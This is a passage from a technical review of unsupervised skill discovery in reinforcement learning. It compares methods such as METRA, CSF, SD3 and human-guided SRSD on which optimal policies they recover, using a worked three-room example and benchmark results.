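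Mutti and colleagues tested the method on River Swim, a chain of six states in which an agent swims up or down against a current. The chain has 64 deterministic policies. With σ = 10, the algorithm returned three policies, although two would have been enough. On a task that rewarded swimming up at the top of the chain, a learner restricted to these three policies found the best of them in fewer than five iterations. A learner with three evenly spaced policies performed far worse, and one with twenty took much longer. The theorem does not explain this success, because its corrected limit at σ = 10 is 2.15R, and no two returns can differ by more than 2R anyway.

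*Statistical Analysis of Policy Space Compression Problem* (Molaei, Restelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how many samples an agent needs to learn such a compressed set accurately. It derives separate limits for policies near the vertices of the policy space and policies in the middle.

Another option is to store a description of the whole set of achievable outcomes instead of a list of policies. Brantley and colleagues compute this set by dynamic programming and use it to find an optimal policy once the reward is specified. Their method assumes an accurate model of the environment.

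### Preparing for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues choose a set of policies by how well the best policy in the set does on the worst possible reward. Rewards are weighted sums of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The algorithm starts with the best policy for a random reward. It then finds the reward on which the current set does worst, learns an optimal policy for that reward, and adds it to the set. It stops when the new policy does no better on that reward than the set already did.

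They prove that the worst-case return rises in every round and that, when the algorithm stops, no single additional policy could raise it. They also prove that discarding the policies that do not attain the best return on the current worst reward does not lower the worst-case return.

This guarantee doesn't require finding every vertex. In the three-room example, with one feature per room and the first step left out, the worst reward for a set of skills penalises the rooms where the skills spend their time. Spreading time evenly therefore gives the best worst-case return, and C spreads it most evenly. Starting from A, the algorithm adds B and then C, and stops with a worst-case return of −0.579. For three such features, Zahavy and colleagues prove that no set can exceed −1/√3 ≈ −0.577. But C alone also achieves −0.579, so the agent may discard A and B. If the algorithm starts from C, it never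 learns A or B.

The worst-case criterion can therefore select only C, the policy that MISL misses, and drop A and B, which MISL finds. An agent with C alone would have no optimal policy for the 85.4% of isotropic tasks on which A or B is optimal. Its largest regret for rewards of length 1 would be 0.552, compared with 0.245 for an agent with A and B, because a policy can protect well against bad rewards and still fall far short of the best return on others.

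The method also did well on average. Zahavy and colleagues tested it in a grid world on 500 random rewards against two baselines. One baseline learned policies for random rewards, and the other learned policies for one feature at a time. To reach an average return of 0.1, their method needed four policies, while the baselines needed seven and nine.

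## What do trained agents recover in practice?

The guarantees for PWSEP and for exact mutual information maximisation assume a learner that can represent every policy and find the global maximum of its objective. Trained agents usually can't do either, because their skills share one limited network and learn from an imperfect discriminator. Gradient updates can also converge to a set of skills that no small change improves, even if a very different set would score higher. In a robot's continuous state space, there may be infinitely many extreme points to find.

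The experiments below all measure proxies for how many vertices a trained agent recovers, rather than counting the vertices themselves. The most common proxy is state coverage, the number of different places the skills visit, which for a walking robot usually means squares on the floor. Others are the return a controller earns by switching between fixed skills, and the return after further training on a task. An agent can have full coverage without having every vertex. In the three-room example, A and B together visit every room, so they have full coverage without C. In an environment that small, one could count the recovered vertices directly by listing all the vertices and comparing them with the occupancies of the trained skills.

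Early benchmark results were mixed. On the 2021 Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), compared with no pretraining, DIAYN pretraining raised scores on all four tasks for a four-legged robot but lowered them on all eight tasks for a two-legged walker and a robot arm, according to scores in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*.

### How METRA works

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that mutual information gives an agent too little reason to explore, because it depends on whether an observer can tell skills apart and not on how different they are. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(s, z) of states and codes and the product p(s)p(z), their distribution if they were independent. METRA replaces this KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance whose ground distance is the temporal distance, the smallest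 number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Temporal distance also makes sense for camera images, where differences in pixel values are a poor measure of how far apart two places are.

Computing this Wasserstein distance directly would be expensive, so METRA simplifies it. A network φ turns each state into a short vector of d features, and the code z is a vector of the same length. The objective looks only at where an episode starts and ends:

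E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z] = E[Σ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z]

The two sides are equal because the features of all the states in between cancel. For every pair of states that are one step apart, φ must also satisfy

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

A path of n steps therefore covers a distance of at most n in feature space. Without this limit, the network could raise the objective just by multiplying all its features by a large number.

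Training alternates between three steps:

1. The agent draws a code z, for example a random direction, and follows π(a|s, z) for an episode.
2. The program updates φ so that the steps taken under z point along z in feature space, with a penalty on steps longer than 1.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z for each step.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, can walk one metre per step, and has two skill codes, 1 and −1. If its two skills each take one step in opposite directions and then stop, their final states already distinguish them perfectly, so walking further adds nothing to the mutual information between the code and the final state. Under METRA, the best φ is the agent's position in metres, so these skills each receive a total reward of 1, while skills that keep walking for 50 steps receive 50.

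However, temporal distance can differ from physical distance. In the earlier ten-metre corridor, where the agent can jump from one end to any point and stay there, every point is one step from the start. There, neither METRA nor mutual information favours skills that land a metre apart over skills that land a centimetre apart. Distances in feature space are also the same in both directions, but travel times may not be. If it takes one step to jump off a ledge and 100 to climb back, φ can place the top and bottom at most 1 apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest an asymmetric distance.

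The METRA paper tested its method on five simulated robots, two with direct access to the state and three with only camera images. With eight random seeds per method, METRA had the best coverage overall. It was the only method that learned to make the four-legged robot and the humanoid move around using images. In tests with four seeds, a controller that switched between METRA's fixed skills was the best or close to the best on five later tasks.

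### Which rewards are METRA's skills optimal for?

In practice, the policy maximises a discounted sum of the step rewards. Collecting the terms for each state gives

E[Σ γᵗ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z] = (1/γ) [Σ ρ(s) φ(s) · z − E[φ(s₀) · z]]

where the first sum runs over an endless episode and ρ is the skill's state occupancy. No policy can change the starting state, so the last term doesn't affect which policy is best. The best policy for the code z is therefore the one that is optimal for the reward φ(s) · z. If training were perfect and z covered all directions, METRA's skills would form a convex coverage set for rewards that are linear in its d features.

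The guarantee covers very few rewards if d is small. Park and colleagues used two features for the ant and two for the humanoid. Their illustration of a two-dimensional feature space shows behaviours that run in every direction but do not cover every leg pose. A reward for holding one leg in the air is outside the guarantee unless the features encode that leg. A reward for standing three metres from the start is also outside it, because a linear function of position has no peak there.

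METRA can still reach a goal state g by following the code

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

which points from the current state to the goal in feature space. If the agent recomputes z as it moves, this is composition, since the agent switches skills along the way.

In the three-room example, ideal METRA training can find C, the vertex that mutual information misses. Let each skill z be a direction in a plane. Each room is one step from the start, so φ can place it anywhere within a distance of 1 from the start. Each action then has an average final position, and these three positions form a triangle. Skill z takes the action whose average position is furthest along z. The objective, averaged over all directions, equals the triangle's perimeter divided by 2π, so training maximizes the perimeter. The best φ places rooms 1 and 2 on almost opposite sides of the start, and room 3 nearly at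 right angles to both. C is then the best action for about 9% of directions. With only one feature and codes 1 and −1, the agent learns only A and B.

### Why loops earn nothing

Without discounting, a skill that ends where it started has a total reward of zero, because φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is zero. With discounting, such a skill can earn some reward for the time it spends away from the start, but going out in the direction of z and staying there earns more.

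The joint angles of a walking robot follow a loop, repeating with every stride. METRA can learn to walk only because the robot's position also changes, and φ can use that change. Park and colleagues coloured the floor in their image-based robot environments so that the agent could infer its position from the camera.

The simulated humanoid in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* lacks this information. It observes its body only relative to itself, so a pose looks the same before and after a stride. With METRA as the basis for the method, the reward for a complete stride fell to zero. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* considers two repairs and finds problems with both. If the state includes the agent's position, which is unbounded, the agent can maximise its reward by moving in different directions, whatever its body does. If the state includes a clock, two poses late in an episode can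 be far apart in feature space although the agent can switch between them in one step. This conflicts with METRA's limit on how far one step can move the agent in feature space, and makes training unstable.

In *Periodic Skill Discovery*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) looked at repetition directly by running 16 skills from each of several methods and breaking the resulting movements down into frequencies. METRA's skills were concentrated in narrow frequency bands. Mutual information methods often produced static or partly random behaviour.

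PSD rewards the agent for repeating a cycle of states. The skill code is a number L, and the skill should repeat every 2L steps. An encoder places states that are L steps apart on opposite sides of a circle with diameter L. Each step around the circle should cover a distance of L sin(π/(2L)), or about 1.57 when L is 20, and the policy's reward is highest at this distance. With L = 20, the simulated ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as intended.

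They then trained a controller to choose among fixed skills in tasks that involved either jumping over irregularly spaced hurdles or walking on ground with varying friction. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. CSD is another method that maximises a distance.

| Task | DIAYN | CSD | METRA | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, hurdles | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Walker, hurdles | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
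| Cheetah, friction | 13.2 | 12.5 | 30.1 | 43.4 |
| Walker, friction | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

PSD had the highest average on every task, although its results varied widely on the cheetah (3.8 ± 2.0 for hurdles and 43.4 ± 19.1 for friction). PSD does not reward exploration, so its pretraining included an added reward for forward speed, which gave it some task information. Every other method received the same reward. These results show that control over timing helps an agent that is already rewarded for running forwards.

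An agent can also be trained on the sum of the PSD and METRA rewards. It then has two codes, one for direction and one for period, and can vary them separately. This adds skills that METRA's reward alone would not encourage, but only skills that differ in their period.

### Is METRA really different from mutual information?

Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA's success does not require Wasserstein distances. Their argument has one part about the features and one about the policy.

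METRA's program uses a single penalty weight for all pairs of neighbouring states, so it limits the average squared step length rather than the length of each step. At the optimum, this average should be exactly 1. In an ant trained for 20 million steps, the average was 0.9884, with some individual steps longer than 1 and others shorter.

Now write x for φ(s′) − φ(s), and let z′ be a code drawn independently of the step. A standard lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and its transitions is

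I(S, S′;Z) ≥ E[x · z] − E[log E[exp(x · z′)]]

Researchers call this a contrastive bound because it compares the code the agent followed with random ones. The first term is METRA's objective. For short steps and codes spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the second term is approximately the average of ‖x‖²/(2d), which penalizes squared step length as METRA does. With d = 2, the predicted factor 1/(2d) is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.2309 in the trained ant. When they trained the features with the contrastive bound instead of METRA's objective, the ant covered just as much ground.

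The policy, however, receives only the first term as its reward. Zheng and colleagues call the second an anti-exploration term, and interpret METRA as mutual information maximisation plus an exploration bonus. When they removed the bonus by putting the second term back into the policy's reward, the agent failed to discover skills.

Even under this interpretation, the smallest-ball theorem does not apply to METRA, because the theorem describes policies that maximise I(S;Z) and METRA's policies maximise a different reward. This is why the theorem and the METRA calculation give different answers about C in the three-room example. "Mutual information skill learning" in this broader sense therefore includes methods that can learn vertices inside the ball.

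From their analysis, Zheng and colleagues derived a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the contrastive bound, with the second term multiplied by 5, and gives the policy the same reward as METRA. Because this reward is linear in the features, CSF learns successor features instead of a single value for each action. They compared CSF with METRA on six simulated robots, using ten seeds:

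| Measure | CSF better | About equal | CSF worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robot arm with bin | Ant, cheetah, humanoid, kitchen | Quadruped |
| Time spent at a given goal | Ant | Cheetah, robot arm with bin | Quadruped, humanoid, kitchen |
| Return with a controller | Ant with several goals | Cheetah with hurdles | Quadruped, cheetah and humanoid with one goal |

Most of the differences are small. With a controller, CSF beat every earlier method except METRA on all five tasks. The number of features determines how many rewards the skills can be optimal for, but a user cannot simply raise it to cover more tasks, because CSF and METRA are both sensitive to it, CSF more so.

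CSF and METRA did not work reliably in a video-game environment with five connected rooms, discrete actions and a layout that changed between episodes. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the discrete actions, the random layouts and the agent's limited view caused the problem. The small environments in which the theory is easiest to check also typically have discrete actions and rooms.

### What do the features represent?

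If CSF's skills are best for rewards that are linear in φ, how useful they are depends on what φ encodes. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) proves that under certain conditions φ(s) = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. An agent that sees only images would then recover positions and velocities, up to a linear transformation.

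The conditions are strong. The skill codes must span the feature space, and the agent's steps under a code z must be spread symmetrically around the direction z. Over all skills, the steps must point equally often in every direction. Each image must correspond to exactly one state, and training must reach the global optimum. Reizinger and colleagues support the conditions on step directions with measurements from trained agents.

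The prediction was tested by fitting a linear map between the learned features and the true state. The fit was strong for robots with direct access to their state. For the quadruped with camera images, the features still matched the state well, but their changes from one step to the next matched the state's changes less closely. Limiting the ant to a small fixed set of skill codes reduced both the fit and the coverage.

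If the theorem holds exactly, CSF's ideal skills are optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the state variables, such as "go as far north as possible" or "move fast and keep low". Most rewards are not of this form. For example, a reward for being at a certain place with a certain pose is not a weighted sum of the perhaps few dozen numbers in a robot's state. Learning the state well therefore doesn't mean the agent has learned the policies for all tasks defined on it.

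Reizinger and colleagues also measured the return of the best skill in a sample, which is close to what an agent gets from selection. In the ant environment, returns rose and fell as they added features, and a feature space too small to represent the whole state still gave good returns. So a set of skills can do well on the chosen test tasks even if its features leave out part of the state.

### Does coverage predict later returns?

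METRA's strong coverage does not carry over to every benchmark. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* compares its method, SD3, with 12 others on URLB. Each agent pretrained for two million steps and then trained for 100,000 steps on each of 12 tasks, with ten seeds. Averaging the published scores over the four tasks for each robot gives:

| Pretraining | Walker | Quadruped | Robot arm |
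|---|---|---|---|
| None | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| DIAYN | 446 | 517 | 18 |
| METRA | 652 | 353 | 143 |
| BeCL | 708 | 720 | 135 |
| CIC | 738 | 583 | 154 |
| SD3 | 723 | 687 | 149 |

CIC and BeCL both learn by contrasting skills, and CIC also rewards visiting varied states. METRA scored higher than an agent without pretraining on 10 of the 12 tasks. But it scored lower than CIC, BeCL and SD3 on the walker and the quadruped, and also lower than DIAYN on the quadruped. On the robot arm, METRA scored slightly higher than BeCL and slightly lower than CIC and SD3.

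*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* calculates each method's overall score by averaging the middle half of its runs, relative to an expert agent. SD3 scored 77.4%, BeCL 75.4%, CIC 75.2% and METRA 61.0%. SD3 leads because it was consistent, ranking second on each of the three robots.

The comparison may be unfair to METRA. Zheng and colleagues' experiments with a controller used skills trained for 64 million steps, 32 times as many as in this benchmark, on robots with direct access to their state. The benchmark also includes standing, flipping and reaching with an arm, where covering a lot of ground helps little.

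The benchmark measures performance after further training, which in the main results started from a randomly chosen skill. A high score therefore means that a typical skill is a good starting point for training on these 12 tasks. It doesn't mean that any skill was already optimal for one of them, or that the set of skills includes a good starting point for other tasks.

SD3's main objective is closer to mutual information than its description suggests. It rewards each skill for visiting states that other skills seldom visit, with a weight λ on the skill's own share of visits. For λ of at least 1, the objective lies between I(S;Z) and I(S;Z) + log λ, so at λ = 1 it is exactly the mutual information. On the quadruped, λ = 1 performed poorly, while values of 1.5 and above worked about equally well. SD3 also adds a bonus for states that are new to the skill. Without the bonus, the skills in a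 maze were easy to tell apart but left part of it unexplored, so SD3, like METRA, needed an exploration reward to cover the environment. When the bonus was too large, each skill's end point became erratic.

### Guiding skills with recorded movements

For a body with many joints, most distinguishable behaviours are useless. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* trained METRA and DIAYN on a simulated humanoid with 69 controls. Under METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random, and DIAYN's skills were not meaningful either. The number of joints may not be the only reason METRA failed, since the agent also lacked the information about its position that leads METRA to reward walking.

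The method RGSD addresses this by giving the agent 20 recorded human movements as examples, including walks, runs, sidesteps and punches. Before the agent acts, an encoder learns to map all the frames of one recording to the same direction on a sphere, and different recordings to different directions.

RGSD then uses DIAYN's reward with this encoder as the discriminator. If the code z is the direction of a recording, the reward is highest in states that the encoder maps to that direction, so the agent learns to imitate the recording. The agent practises imitation in 70% of episodes and follows random directions in the rest. The random directions lead to new movements related to the recorded ones. A penalty keeps the encoder close to what it learned from the recordings.

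The agent learned to sidestep and walk backwards while turning, although the recordings of these styles contain no turns. This helped in a later task, where a controller had to reach a goal in a 20-by-20-metre arena while moving in a requested style. Only RGSD reliably did both. CALM, an imitation method, also reached the goals, but by running forwards instead of using the requested style. When no style was required, most methods eventually reached nearly all the goals, and RGSD learned fastest.

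The drawback is that the agent gets little practice at behaviours unlike the recordings, such as crawling, rolling or getting up, because its episodes start in recorded poses and end if it falls. A policy for one of these behaviours could be the only optimal one for some reward, and the agent would probably have to learn it from scratch. This tradeoff is reasonable if the later tasks call for ordinary human movement.

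### Guiding skills with human labels

People can also guide an agent by judging what it does. In SRSD, the method from *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person watches short clips and labels each one with a type of behaviour, such as "running", or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. SRSD divides the skill codes equally among the relevant types and rewards each skill for behaviour that the network assigns to its type. It combines this reward with others for diversity and exploration, and increases the weight of the label-based reward as labels accumulate.

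Earlier methods asked people which of two clips they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues show that as the number of types grows, such a comparison becomes less likely to be informative about any particular type, while the chance that a label is informative does not fall. In a circular room with up to 16 target sectors, the skills of an agent trained on preferences covered the targets noticeably less well once there were four or more targets. SRSD's skills covered them more evenly.

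The share of relevant labels also depends on how the program chooses clips. When it picked clips at random, only 2% of the labels for a hopping robot named a relevant type. Using the prediction network to help choose clips raised the share to more than half for every robot.

On four simulated robots, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each of the other methods on a randomly chosen task, whether the agent used a random skill, selected the best from a sample or trained further. Its advantage over the best preference method, HaSD, was clear only after further training. But a program supplied the labels in these tests, and the relevant types of behaviour were the test tasks, so the agent learned about those tasks during pretraining, which unguided methods cannot do. The results show that SRSD uses this information well, but not how it would perform on a task that nobody had labelled.

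In the only trial with people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, in a two-dimensional room with four target sectors. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time.

This guidance suits the uneven reward distributions users usually have, because it directs skills towards the differences people care about. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that SRSD learns only skills that are meaningful to people, and consider this desirable for aligned behaviour. The labels can also add a vertex that mutual information would leave out. In the three-room example, skills A and B each end up in room 3 one time in ten, so a person would see some clips of that room. If the person labels those clips as a relevant type, and the reward for matching the label is large enough, the skill for that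 type learns to take action C. If the person marks them as irrelevant, the incentive to learn C is even weaker than before, and selection leaves out the optimal policy for a later task with its reward in room 3.
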